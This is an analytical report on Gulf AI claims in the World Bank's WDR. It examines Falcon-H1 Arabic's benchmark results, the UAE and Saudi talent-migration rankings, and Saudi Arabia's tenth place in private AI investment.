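Nayyar claims that models trained from scratch on local languages beat "some of the other models" in those languages. This claim is cautious, since it would be true even if a local model beat only a few weak rivals. It would be more useful to compare local models with good models of about the same size from elsewhere.

The WDR gives a good reason to expect an advantage. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but everyday dialects differ markedly from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language on which developers usually train and test their models. In one study the World Bank cites, replacing a single key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent and another model's from 90 to about 55 percent.

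TII's announcement of Falcon-H1 Arabic includes the following results, in percent.

| Test | 3 billion | 7 billion | 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard (a range of language tasks) | About 62 | 71.7 | About 75 |
| 3LM (science and mathematics), native questions | About 82 | About 92 | About 96 |
| 3LM, synthetic questions | About 73 | About 85 | About 94 |
| ArabCulture (Arab culture) | About 62 | Almost 80 | Almost 80 |
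| AraDice (dialects and culture) | About 50 | Mid-50s | About 53 |

On the leaderboard's tasks, the smallest version beat Google's Gemma-4B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini by roughly ten points. These results are the best evidence for Nayyar's claim, because all three are general models of similar size from outside the region. The 7-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-8B, and the largest beat Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has twice as many parameters. TII also reports that its models beat Fanar, ALLaM and AceGPT2, but those were trained for Arabic too, so these results don't show whether local training helps.

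TII ran these tests itself, but it was fair to at least one competitor, using a newer version of ALLaM that scored higher than the one on the public leaderboard. The results can't isolate the effect of Arabic training, because Falcon and its rivals also differ in age, architecture and general data. Because the Arabic versions almost certainly began as Falcon-H1, their scores support cheap further training on local text but provide little evidence about building from scratch.

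The dialect scores are less impressive. The largest version scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter version on AraDice and level with it on ArabCulture, though it scored higher in science and mathematics. Since the larger model did no better on dialects, a shortage of good dialect text is a more likely explanation for the weak scores than model size.

In August 2025, *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* credited Falcon Arabic with strong coverage of regional dialects. Five months later, TII reported that users had found the model struggled in areas including dialects, long texts, mathematics and specialised knowledge. TII greatly increased the amount of dialect text in the training data for Falcon-H1 Arabic. *Falcon H1 Arabic* lists Gulf, Levantine, North African and Egyptian Arabic as supported and says that the Arabic training data did not rely on machine translation.

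*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) found the same weakness in many other models. It tested 19 open-weight models, some Arabic and some multilingual, on dialects that included Saudi and Emirati. The models performed substantially worse in the dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic and English. Telling a model which dialect to expect didn't reliably help, and a model that could recognise a dialect was only somewhat more likely to reason well in it. The test included the general Falcon-H1 but predates Falcon-H1 Arabic, so it can't show whether TII's extra dialect data helped.

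A model's ability to recognise a dialect is only weakly related to its ability to reason in it, which matters when reading other Arabic results. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on another family of Arabic models from the UAE, includes a test in which a model identifies a sentence's dialect from five options. A good score on this test doesn't mean that a chatbot can answer a question about a visa in the same dialect. The paper also tests translation from eight dialects, including the Najdi dialect of Saudi Arabia but not Emirati.

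Building a model for Arabic doesn't guarantee good results. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared seven Arabic-centred models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that their scores varied widely. A team's data and methods evidently matter a great deal.

General models may also improve at small languages without local effort. According to a note on page 95 of the WDR, recent generative models are doing increasingly well in the 13 official languages of Mali. The study behind the note used Anthropic's Claude. Arabic is in a better position than those languages because it has more training data. It accounts for 2.4 percent of the training datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and is among the ten largest languages in the WDR's chart of them. The case for a locally trained model is therefore weaker for Modern Standard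 Arabic than for the dialects, where there is also less evidence for Falcon.

The tests support a narrow version of Nayyar's claim. Further training on Arabic gave small models an advantage over general models of similar size available in 2025. There is no comparable evidence that training from scratch was necessary, or that Falcon outperforms the world's best models in Arabic.

### Falcon in late 2026

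In its launch post for Falcon-H1, TII compared the largest version, which has 34 billion parameters, with open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. The technical report says this version rivals or outperforms leading models with up to about 70 billion parameters, which is a strong result for its size. But TII ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in "non-thinking" mode, which switches off the step-by-step reasoning that helps most with hard problems. This made the comparison fair, because Falcon-H1 had no special training in reasoning, but it didn't show Qwen3's best performance.

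By late 2026 all those rivals were more than a year old, and newer models had far overtaken them. Falcon-H1 is well behind the best open-weight models and is not a frontier model. TII's launch posts for Falcon-H1 and its Arabic version do not compare them with the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The WDR's charts of where AI models come from do not list the UAE separately, so any UAE models fall under "other countries". The United States accounts for 50 percent of all models and 71 percent of frontier models.

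Falcon fits the WDR's category of "small AI" better than "advancing". One of the report's spotlights recommends small AI, tools that work without a large data centre or a constant internet connection. In its rough guide, models with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop, and those with 10 to 100 billion fit on one server. Five of the six versions of Falcon-H1 are in the first group and the largest is in the second. A health ministry that wants an Arabic assistant on its own server might reasonably choose Falcon-H1 Arabic over a stronger model it can only rent.

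The licence, which TII's *Falcon H1* calls the TII Falcon License, makes this practical. TII describes it as permissive and based on Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. TII also calls the models open-source, but the World Bank reserves that term for models whose makers also give access to the training data. Falcon-H1's training data include proprietary material, so "open-weight" fits better. A ministry that has downloaded the model can keep using it, but would depend on TII or someone else to release a better one as the old one falls behind.

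### First place in sovereign AI

Falcon does come first in one international comparison, a study of 170 models from more than 80 countries by the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that Counterpoint assessed who owns each model, how much of it the developers built themselves, how well it handles the native language and whether people use it. Falcon H1 led on all four, helped by its use in government services such as TAMM. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is also in the leading group, along with Jais 2 and K2 Think V2.

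This index measures control, and a country can score well on it without having the most capable model. It counts government-affiliated ownership as a strength, which makes sense for a state worried about losing access to foreign AI but doesn't help users get correct answers.

Counterpoint's definition of sovereignty also seems to leave out hardware. The technical paper on Falcon-H1R reports speed tests on Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls. Abu Dhabi can keep and modify Falcon without anyone's permission, but it needs foreign chips to train the next version, so the WDR's warning about depending on them applies to Abu Dhabi too.

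## AI workers and researchers moving to the two countries

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both recruit many of their AI specialists abroad. To measure this migration, the WDR uses LinkedIn profiles for the broad AI workforce and data from the firm Zeki for a smaller group of researchers and inventors. Both figures are net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures.

In 2025 the UAE ranked second and Saudi Arabia fourth on the LinkedIn measure. Saudi Arabia ranked third on the Zeki measure, and the UAE tied for fourth. Two Dubai newspapers nonetheless reported, based on Zeki's figure, that the UAE came first in the world.

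### AI workers on LinkedIn

On page 73, the World Bank names the five economies with the highest net flow of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. It omits the values, which are in its source, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Luxembourg gained 5.23 AI workers per 10,000 members, the UAE 4.40, Australia 1.79, Saudi Arabia 1.77 and Switzerland 1.72. The United States gained 1.22. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reported the UAE's second place in June, two months before the WDR came out.

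According to the methods appendix to Stanford HAI's report, LinkedIn counts members as AI workers if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. Members report their own skills, and AI engineering means designing, building or running AI systems, so skill in using chatbots doesn't count. The job criterion includes people who have since moved to other work.

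LinkedIn records a move when a member changes the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. It then calculates:

net AI migration = (AI workers arriving − AI workers leaving) ÷ all LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

The migration data come from a partnership between LinkedIn and the World Bank Group, so the Bank helped produce figures that it later cited from Stanford. The figures cover about 50 economies, but not China or Qatar. LinkedIn warns that professional and regional culture affects how people use the site. The data miss moves by researchers who have no profile or never update it.

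A second AI Index chart tracks the same measure from 2021 but gives different values for 2025. In that chart, Luxembourg is at 7.76 and the UAE at 6.52, while Saudi Arabia is sixth at 2.02, behind Cyprus, Ireland and Switzerland as well. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference beside either chart. The UAE's position looks solid because it is second in both, fairly close to Luxembourg and far ahead of third place. Saudi Arabia's fourth place in the first chart is much less certain, and only 0.07 separates third place from fifth there.

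### How the rate favours small countries

The UAE's rate of 4.40 per 10,000 means it gained 440 AI workers for every million LinkedIn members, compared with 122 per million in the United States. The United States almost certainly still gained more AI workers in total, because it would need only about 3.6 times as many LinkedIn members as the UAE to match its gain, and its population is about 31 times as large.

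Dividing by membership allows comparison between countries of different sizes, but it also makes the results of small countries much more volatile. If a new research centre hires 50 AI engineers from abroad, the rate rises by 1.0 in a country with 500,000 LinkedIn members, which is more than half of Saudi Arabia's score, but by only 0.005 in a country with 100 million members. A large country needs tens of thousands of AI workers to move there to reach the top of the list, whereas a small one needs a few hundred. A small country can also fall just as fast, and Estonia lost more AI workers than it gained in 2025.

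The rate also doesn't show whether a country attracts AI workers in particular. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and the workforce has grown through immigration for decades, so one would expect the country to gain data scientists along with nurses and accountants. A better test would compare the migration of AI workers with that of other workers.

According to Stanford HAI, hiring of AI workers outgrew overall hiring in 2025 by 8.6 percent in the UAE and 5.5 percent in Saudi Arabia. The figure for the United States was 9.0 percent, so the shift toward hiring AI workers was no stronger in the two Gulf countries.

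### Top AI authors and inventors

Zeki's data cover fewer people. Zeki Data (2025) describes itself as a UK-based data intelligence company. It collects career information that people and companies have published online, and buys more from other firms. For the AI Index, it identified 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. It looks for people who create new technology rather than only apply existing technology.

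"Top" is a generous label for a group that large. About a third of those in the UAE and 39 percent of those in Saudi Arabia have a PhD. Many are presumably capable engineers who have a few publications but whom the leading AI companies would not compete to hire.

The data cover 21 countries and exclude China, a serious gap in any world ranking because China publishes more AI research than any other country. They also exclude Luxembourg, which ranks first on the LinkedIn measure.

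Figure 2.2 of the WDR (page 72) shows each country's average monthly net flow from the end of 2011 to the end of 2024. The United States gained 197 people a month and India lost 200. The UAE gained 1, which put it tenth of the 21 countries, and Saudi Arabia lost 1. These values are rounded, so the UAE's average gain could be from about 6 to 18 people a year.

Taking the two measures together, the World Bank argues that the best researchers keep going to places that already lead, above all the United States, while countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia can still build a wider AI workforce. The measures can move in opposite directions, as in Singapore, which gained 1.36 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025 but lost top authors and inventors.

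The United States' net gain fell from 324.6 people a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, which fits less well with the idea that top researchers keep going there. The World Bank reports these figures in endnote 20 (pages 79–80), along with the 2025 figures for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### What 2.58 means in people

The endnote puts the UAE's net flow in 2025 at 2.58. Zeki counts arrivals and departures month by month and then averages them over twelve months, so the unit is people per month. Multiplying by twelve gives the total for the year:

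2.58 × 12 ≈ 31 people

The UAE gained about 31 more top AI authors and inventors than it lost. The other countries' figures also become whole numbers when multiplied by twelve, as they would if they were averages of twelve monthly counts.

The table combines the World Bank's long-term averages with the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI. The last column shows each country's gain divided by its number of top authors and inventors.

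| Country | Monthly net flow, 2011–24 | Monthly net flow, 2025 | People in 2025 | Top authors and inventors | Gain per 1,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 197 | 26.00 | 312 | 220,520 | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 5.17 | 62 | 34,370 | 1.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | −1 | 3.08 | 37 | 3,430 | 10.8 |
| UAE | 1 | 2.58 | 31 | 3,090 | 10.0 |
| Spain | −6 | 2.58 | 31 | 9,170 | 3.4 |
| Denmark | 2 | 2.08 | 25 | 3,900 | 6.4 |
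| Singapore | −2 | −2.58 | −31 | 6,610 | −4.7 |

The World Bank seems to have dropped the minus sign from Singapore's figure. Its endnote lists Singapore with Spain and the UAE as countries with a net gain, but Stanford HAI's chart shows a net loss of 2.58 for Singapore. The totals support the chart because they nearly balance. In 2025, countries with net gains gained 502 people in total, and those with net losses lost 498. If Singapore had gained 31 people instead of losing them, the gains would exceed the losses by 66.

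The gains and losses cancel neatly, as do the 2011–24 averages. This is odd, because these mostly rich countries should gain many more people than they lose if Zeki counted arrivals from the whole world. The most likely explanation is that the data include only moves among the 21 countries. If so, the UAE's 31 leaves out researchers who moved to Abu Dhabi from Cairo, Islamabad or Beijing, and the real inflow could be considerably larger. The same would be true of Saudi Arabia. Stanford HAI's description of the data doesn't mention such a limit, so this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

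### How a few moves change the ranking

With numbers this small, one employer can change a country's rank. If a research centre such as TII had recruited seven more people from abroad in 2025, the UAE's total would have been 38 and its average 3.17, ahead of Saudi Arabia's. If seven more had left, the total would have been 24 and the average 2.00, below Denmark's. A difference of fourteen people could therefore have placed the UAE anywhere from third to sixth. A move between the two Gulf states is a loss for one and a gain for the other, so four researchers moving from Riyadh to Abu Dhabi would have been enough to put the UAE ahead.

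The UAE's rise from tenth place to joint fourth also owes more to declines in other countries than to its own growth. Germany gained an average of 17 people a month in 2011–24, Canada 13 and the Netherlands 7, but all three had net losses in 2025, as did Australia and Sweden. Switzerland's gain fell almost to zero. If the UAE had gained one person a month in 2025, as in the earlier period, it would still have climbed to sixth.

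The most recent figures are the least reliable because people often wait months before adding a new job to their profile, especially after a layoff or a career break. When someone's record has a gap, Zeki assumes they still live at their last known location. The twelve-month average smooths out some of the resulting jumps, but it can't account for unreported moves. The 2025 figures could therefore change as people update their profiles, and a correction of ten people would noticeably change the UAE's figure.

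### The claim that the UAE came first

Al Bayan's *البنك الدولي* ("The World Bank", 2026) reported on 6 August that the UAE led the world in net inflows of top AI authors and inventors, at 2.58 "points", up from a past average of −2. A day later, Ata reported the same ranking and score in Gulf News and called the score a sharp reversal of the UAE's historical average.

The figure of 2.58 is genuine, but the ranking is wrong. Endnote 20 puts the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia ahead of the UAE, and the American figure is ten times as high. The UAE's figure represents only 31 people and is not a score or a number of points.

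Al Bayan's past average for the UAE is also wrong. In Figure 2.2, the UAE's value is 1, while −2 is the value for Israel and Singapore. The UAE was already gaining a few researchers each year, so the change in 2025 was an increase rather than a reversal. Saudi Arabia did see a reversal, going from losing about 12 people a year to gaining 37.

The UAE doesn't rank first after adjusting for size either. Relative to the number of top authors and inventors already in each country, Saudi Arabia was slightly ahead of the UAE, and both did far better than the United States. Relative to population, Denmark gained about four people per million residents and the UAE about three.

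The UAE does come first in the AI Index on a different measure, growth in AI workers' share of LinkedIn members. Stanford HAI's data show that this share rose by 121 percent in the UAE between 2019 and 2025, compared with 120 percent in India and 113 percent in Saudi Arabia. Gulf News' *UAE records world’s highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years* reported the UAE figure in May, after Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the interior minister, shared it on X.

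That growth started from a low base. In 2025, AI workers made up about 0.7 percent of LinkedIn members in the UAE, compared with 2.1 percent in Israel, which had the highest share. A programmer who has lived in Dubai for ten years and adds two AI skills to a profile raises the share as much as a newcomer does, so the growth isn't a measure of migration. Residents adding skills may explain much of it, because Stanford HAI also found that AI engineering skills were spreading faster in the UAE than almost anywhere else.

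### Long-term visas

Ata wrote that the World Bank attributed part of the UAE's success with AI talent to long-term residency incentives for AI specialists. Al Bayan made the weaker claim that the UAE had reinforced the trend with such incentives, which doesn't rule out other causes for the inflow. The World Bank doesn't mention visas where it presents the talent figures (pages 72 and 73 and endnote 20). It says there only that countries outside the frontier are "actively building competitive AI hubs".

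The UAE's golden visa, introduced in 2019, gives skilled professionals, researchers and investors renewable residence, usually for ten years, without an employer as sponsor. This is a considerable advantage because a foreigner's right to stay in the UAE normally depends on a job. Saudi Arabia launched its Premium Residency in the same year, and in 2024 added a category for people with special talents, including researchers.

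These visas plausibly help. An engineer with a family is more likely to move to Abu Dhabi if losing a job doesn't mean leaving the country. The visas may also lead people already there to stay, and each person who stays raises the net flow as much as a new arrival does.

Neither talent measure can show that the visas caused the inflow. LinkedIn's migration data begin in 2019, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Zeki's data go back further but show only a small rise, from roughly 12 people a year to 31, and the higher figure comes six years after the golden visa began. Saudi Arabia also offers long-term residence, but its migration rate in LinkedIn's data is less than half the UAE's.

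AI workers and researchers have other good reasons to move. Neither country taxes salaries, both governments spend heavily on AI, and jobs are plentiful. In 2025, 2.9 percent of job advertisements in the UAE asked for AI skills, slightly more than the 2.6 percent in the United States. Meanwhile, far fewer researchers were moving to the United States, and some who would have gone there may have chosen the Gulf instead.

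Testing whether golden visas attract or keep AI specialists would require knowing how many specialists received them. Researchers could then compare specialists who just met the visa's salary requirement with similar people who just missed it. If those who met it came or stayed in much larger numbers, the visa would probably be the reason. The LinkedIn and Zeki data can't be used for this test because they don't include visa types.

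### Whether the inflow lasted into 2026

Both measures end in 2025, so they don't show whether the inflow continued despite the regional war in 2026, which gave foreign workers a reason to leave or postpone a move. The National called the UAE a magnet for AI professionals in June 2026, but the figures in its article also cover 2025.

Even the first figures for 2026 may understate any departures. An engineer who left Dubai during the fighting and worked remotely from London might not have updated their location on LinkedIn, especially if they planned to return. Zeki would also count them as being in the UAE until a new job or address appeared online. A lasting loss could take a year or more to appear in either dataset.

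BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (June 2026) reports a 19 percent drop in international moves by people with PhDs, the steepest of any group it follows. English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. The 19 percent figure covers all fields, not just AI, and doesn't isolate the effect of the war. If AI researchers follow the same pattern, the Gulf states could keep their places in the ranking, or even rise, while attracting fewer people.

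## Saudi Arabia's place in private AI investment

AI companies in Saudi Arabia raised $2.03 billion of private investment in 2025, the tenth-highest total in the world. This ranking is Saudi Arabia's main result in the Gulf coverage, and it is better supported than the UAE's claims to first place for talent and a top-10 place for ChatGPT use. The total is harder to interpret as a measure of Saudi AI, because the state leads the country's AI spending and a count of private investment can easily miss that money.

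### The sentence on page 250

In chapter 7, the World Bank describes how governments can attract private money to build data centres. India gave data centres infrastructure status, which opened up more sources of finance, while Malaysia and Thailand made their rules clearer. Saudi Arabia, which the World Bank counts "among the top 10 countries in terms of global private AI investment", offers tax breaks and special economic zones, which have their own tax and customs rules. The World Bank gives no year, dollar amount or exact rank in that sentence.

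Its only citation is an April 2026 blog post by Donovan Vanderbilt about cloud and data-centre investment. On what appears to be the same website, Vanderbilt lists official Saudi publications, disclosures by the country's sovereign wealth fund and World Bank data among the site's sources. The site doesn't just repeat the government's views, since it also carries a harsh investigation into the deaths of migrant workers. But a blog is a weak source for a World Bank flagship report, and possibly a circular one, because the site draws on World Bank data. The rank doesn't depend on the blog, because the overview's endnote cites the AI Index for it.

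The sentence also combines two kinds of investment that the AI Index reports separately. Saudi Arabia's rank is based on money that investors put into AI companies, whereas the tax incentives are meant to get data centres built. If Amazon builds a data centre near Riyadh with its own cash, Stanford HAI counts the spending as capital expenditure, not private investment. A country could attract a dozen data centres this way without rising in the private investment ranking, so Saudi Arabia's tenth place is not evidence that its incentives worked.

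The zones' rules were also still being worked out in 2026. *Saudi Arabia's Special Economic Zones* (2026), a newsletter from the tax advisers Andersen, reports that the Saudi tax authority has been issuing further guidance on how the tax and customs rules apply in practice. Investors may have acted on the broad promise of low taxes before the rules were settled, but it is hard to credit the zones with much of the money raised in 2025.

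### Tenth in 2025, outside the top 15 since 2013

The table gives Stanford HAI's figures in billions of dollars. The limits for Saudi Arabia and the UAE are based on their absence from one of the two top-15 lists, assuming that the lists considered every country.

| Rank in 2025 | Country | 2025 | Total, 2013–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 285.88 | 757.27 |
| 2 | China | 12.41 | 131.83 |
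| 3 | United Kingdom | 5.90 | 34.07 |
| 4 | France | 4.36 | 15.57 |
| 5 | Canada | 4.28 | 19.59 |
| 6 | India | 4.09 | 15.39 |
| 7 | Germany | 3.89 | 17.16 |
| 8 | Israel | 3.58 | 18.54 |
| 9 | Australia | 2.52 | 6.50 |
| 10 | Saudi Arabia | 2.03 | At most 4.24 |
| 11 | Singapore | 1.82 | 9.09 |
| 12 | South Korea | 1.78 | 10.75 |
| 15 | Sweden | 0.97 | 8.24 |
| Below 15 | UAE | At most 0.97 | 4.24 |

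Saudi AI companies raised 0.6 percent of the year's world total of $344.66 billion in private AI investment. Chinese companies raised six times as much as Saudi ones, and American companies raised 141 times as much as Saudi ones.

Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* reported the same rank and amount from the AI Index itself, and called tenth place significant for an economy outside the G7 group of large rich democracies. Half of the top ten are outside the G7, so Saudi Arabia's lead over two G7 members is more impressive. Japan had $1.11 billion, and Italy didn't make the top 15. The ranking isn't adjusted for population, and the Saudi total comes to about $58 per resident, against roughly $300 in eleventh-placed Singapore.

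The UAE raised no more than Sweden's $0.97 billion in private AI investment in 2025, less than half the Saudi total. Over the period since 2013, however, the UAE ranks fifteenth and Saudi Arabia is not on the list.

These two lists also show how recent the Saudi result is. If Saudi Arabia raised at most $4.24 billion in thirteen years, including $2.03 billion in 2025, it raised at most $2.21 billion in the previous twelve years, or about $184 million a year. The UAE raised at least $3.27 billion over the same twelve years. Saudi Arabia's tenth place reflects one exceptional year, so the World Bank's phrase "is among the top 10" suggests a more settled position than the data support.

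### What counts as private investment

Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from the data firm Quid, which tracks mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, public share offerings and private investment. These totaled $581.69 billion worldwide in 2025. The country ranking counts only private investment, in which companies raise money directly from chosen investors (for example, in venture capital rounds) instead of on a stock exchange.

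The data include only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. If a hundred Saudi startups had each raised $1 million, the country's total would leave out $100 million. Adding that amount would raise the Saudi figure by about 5 percent, which would not be enough to move the country past Australia.

Stanford HAI's introduction to the charts does not explain how Quid assigns a deal to a country. It refers to the amount the United States has "attracted", which suggests that the company's location matters rather than the investor's. A startup with its staff in Riyadh and its legal home in Delaware could still count as Saudi or American, and that choice might decide the rank of a country with few large deals.

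It isn't clear from the introduction whether a sovereign wealth fund counts as a private investor either. Stanford HAI warns that the figures do not account for government-backed funding "in countries like China", where the state sets up investment funds to support its priorities. This suggests that Quid leaves state money out. But state and private investors often take part in the same round. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 from investors that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. To remove the state's share, Quid would have to know how much each investor paid, and companies seldom publish that. Most likely, Quid counts mixed rounds in full and excludes money that comes only from a government, but this is a guess, because Stanford HAI doesn't fully explain the method beside the charts.

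Leaving out public money matters more for some countries than for others. In its policy chapter, Stanford HAI puts American public contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. That is less than 3 percent of the private investment counted in the United States since 2013, so excluding it barely changes the American total. Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment in China that Quid recorded from 2013 to 2025. Saudi Arabia is probably closer to the Chinese case, since a state company leads its national AI effort.

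### How one deal can change the rank

Saudi Arabia was only $210 million ahead of Singapore, and would have come eleventh if a single $220 million deal had fallen through. It needed another $500 million to overtake Australia.

One company's fundraising can change a country's rank considerably. Sweden came fifteenth with $0.97 billion. If one Swedish company had raised another $1.1 billion, the country's total would have reached $2.07 billion, putting it tenth and pushing Saudi Arabia out of the top 10. Deals of that size are rare but no longer extraordinary. Quid recorded 5,505 deals in 2025, of which 28 were worth more than $1 billion.

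Some individual companies raised more than all of Saudi Arabia did. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in one round in November 2025. That amount alone would have placed a country tenth in private AI investment. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March of that year was about twenty times the Saudi total.

The Saudi figure may come mostly from a few large deals. Saudi Arabia, Belgium and Sweden are the only countries in the top 15 for private AI investment that are not in the top 15 for the number of newly funded AI companies. Spain, 15th on the second list, had 33 such companies, so Saudi Arabia had 33 or fewer. Singapore raised less money but had 49. The comparison is imperfect because the count excludes companies that had raised money in earlier years.

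Sharikat Mubasher's *The AI Imperative*, an opinion piece, cites the data firm MAGNiTT's figure of $860 million in Saudi venture funding across all industries in the first half of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be $1.72 billion, less than the $2.03 billion the AI Index reports for AI alone. Either funding was much higher in the second half, or the AI Index total includes large deals that MAGNiTT doesn't class as venture funding. A list of the deals would show which, but Stanford HAI publishes only the country's total.

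### Humain and the Public Investment Fund

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the country's main investor in AI. In May 2025 it launched the company Humain to build data centres, sell cloud computing and develop an Arabic language model. Arab News' *MODON signs $266m contracts with private sector to improve industrial infrastructure* describes Humain as the central national entity for developing AI and investing in it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company.

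Much of what Humain does can't affect Saudi Arabia's rank if the count leaves out purely state money. For example, if the PIF gave Humain $10 billion to buy chips and build data centres, the AI Index would record no private investment. If Humain then sold a $2 billion stake to an American private equity firm, Saudi Arabia's total would roughly double from its 2025 level, although the state had supplied five times as much as the firm.

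State money invested abroad adds to other countries' totals. The website AI in Arabia reports that Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and received about 0.24 percent of SpaceX after the two companies combined. That investment was larger than all the private AI investment counted in Saudi Arabia in 2025. If it counts at all, it should count towards the American total for 2026, because xAI is an American company.

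The UAE is an even clearer example. Besides investing in Anthropic, MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in 2025 to launch Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres. The UAE ranks below the top 15 because its own AI companies raised little from investors that year, and the ranking does not measure how much the UAE invests in AI.

### Announced sums and money spent

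The sums in Saudi announcements are far larger than the $2.03 billion in the AI Index. According to Sharikat Mubasher, the government announced $14.9 billion of AI-related investments at the 2025 LEAP technology conference in Riyadh. That May, Humain and Amazon Web Services announced a $5 billion plan for an "AI Zone" in the country. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads in AI security, privacy, cryptography and women’s empowerment* describes this as an investment by both companies, so Amazon's own contribution may be well below $5 billion.

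In October 2025 Humain agreed to build data centres with the operator AirTrunk. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* puts the first phase at an estimated $3 billion. The communications ministry (MCIT) says that more than 56.2 billion riyals, or about $15 billion, has been invested in completed and continuing work on data centres and digital infrastructure, a broader category than AI.

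| Item | Amount | What the figure is | Part of the Saudi total in the AI Index? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $2.03 billion | Deals recorded by Quid | Yes |
| AI investments announced at LEAP, 2025 | $14.9 billion | An announcement | Not in full |
| AWS and Humain's AI Zone, May 2025 | $5 billion | An announcement | Not in full |
| Humain and AirTrunk's first phase, October 2025 | $3 billion | An estimate for a planned project | Not in full |
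| Data centres and digital infrastructure | About $15 billion | Investment reported by MCIT | Probably very little |
| Humain's stake in xAI, February 2026 | $3 billion | A reported purchase | No, it went to an American company |

Some of these amounts may include others, so they shouldn't be added together. The AI Zone and the AirTrunk project are each larger than the Saudi total for 2025, so Quid can't have counted either in full. It probably counted neither, since an agreement to build a data centre over several years isn't a funding round. None of the announcements gives the amount Humain had paid out by late 2026.

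Data-centre capacity is a better guide to what has been built. Engineers measure it by the electrical power a site can supply to its computers, in megawatts (MW). MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026) puts Saudi capacity at 68 MW in 2021, 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Capacity therefore grew by an average of 93 MW a year up to 2025, then by 27 MW in one quarter, which is a slightly faster pace. These figures include data centres unrelated to AI.

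Saudi Arabia's capacity is still small by the standards of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which begins in 2027, is for 4,500 MW, nearly ten times the country's total in early 2026.

### Chips and the war

AI data centres need advanced chips, and the best ones are American designs. The United States has restricted their export since 2018. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which were then among the most powerful chips available.

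If each chip needs about 2 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, or around 15 percent of Saudi Arabia's data-centre capacity in early 2026. At an assumed $50,000 each, including the surrounding equipment, they would cost $1.75 billion, almost as much as the country's private AI investment for 2025. The AI Index would not count this spending as private investment, because buying chips is not a funding round.

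Saudi Arabia's access to more chips depends on US government decisions. The WDR describes Pax Silica, a US-led declaration whose signatories agree to cooperate on securing the AI supply chain. When the World Bank finished the report, the fourteen signatories included the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia (pages 204–205). Signing does not itself permit a country to buy chips, and Humain got its first approval without Saudi Arabia having signed.

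The regional war has made data centres in the Gulf a riskier investment. In March 2026, according to the WDR (page 251), Iranian drone strikes damaged large cloud data centres there, and investors and insurers began to reassess standard policies, which exclude war losses. A company can't move a data centre when fighting breaks out, and it has already spent most of the money by the time the centre opens.

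The Saudi government kept seeking investors after the strikes. MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), published in August, offers strategic investors "tailored incentives" and gives an expected annual return of 16 to 20 percent on AI data centres. If war insurance cost 2 percent of a building's value each year, it would reduce that return by roughly two percentage points, which an investor could accept. Finding an insurer willing to cover several billion dollars at one site would be a bigger problem, and a company that can't find one might ask the Saudi state to take on the risk.

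The World Bank wrote in August 2026 that Saudi Arabia "is" in the top 10, but the AI Index total it used ends in December 2025, before the war. Investors may have held back in 2026, but one large foreign investment in Humain would be enough to keep the country in the top 10 or even move it up.

### Whether private money follows state money

Supporters of the Saudi approach argue that the state has to invest first. Private investors avoid a market that has few AI companies, little computing power and no record of success. A state company can build the data centres, sign up as the first large customer and share the early losses, which makes the next project safer for other investors. AWS and AirTrunk both chose Humain as their partner. In chapter 7, the World Bank suggests a milder version of this approach, in which governments invest alongside private funds. Its example is a South Korean programme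 that finances AI products close to market only if private investors supply at least 30 percent.

The timing fits this argument. Saudi Arabia's private AI investment in 2025 was at least eleven times its yearly average for 2013–24. By the same calculation, Australia's was under eight times its average and France's under five. The worldwide boom doesn't explain the difference well, since most of it happened in the United States, and private AI investment elsewhere grew by about 41 percent in 2025. Sharikat Mubasher credits government policy with a crucial part in the rise of Saudi venture capital, which more than doubled in a year. The number of deals grew by only 31 percent, while the average deal size grew by about 65 percent. The larger deals could mean that Saudi startups had matured or that a few favoured ones received most of the money.

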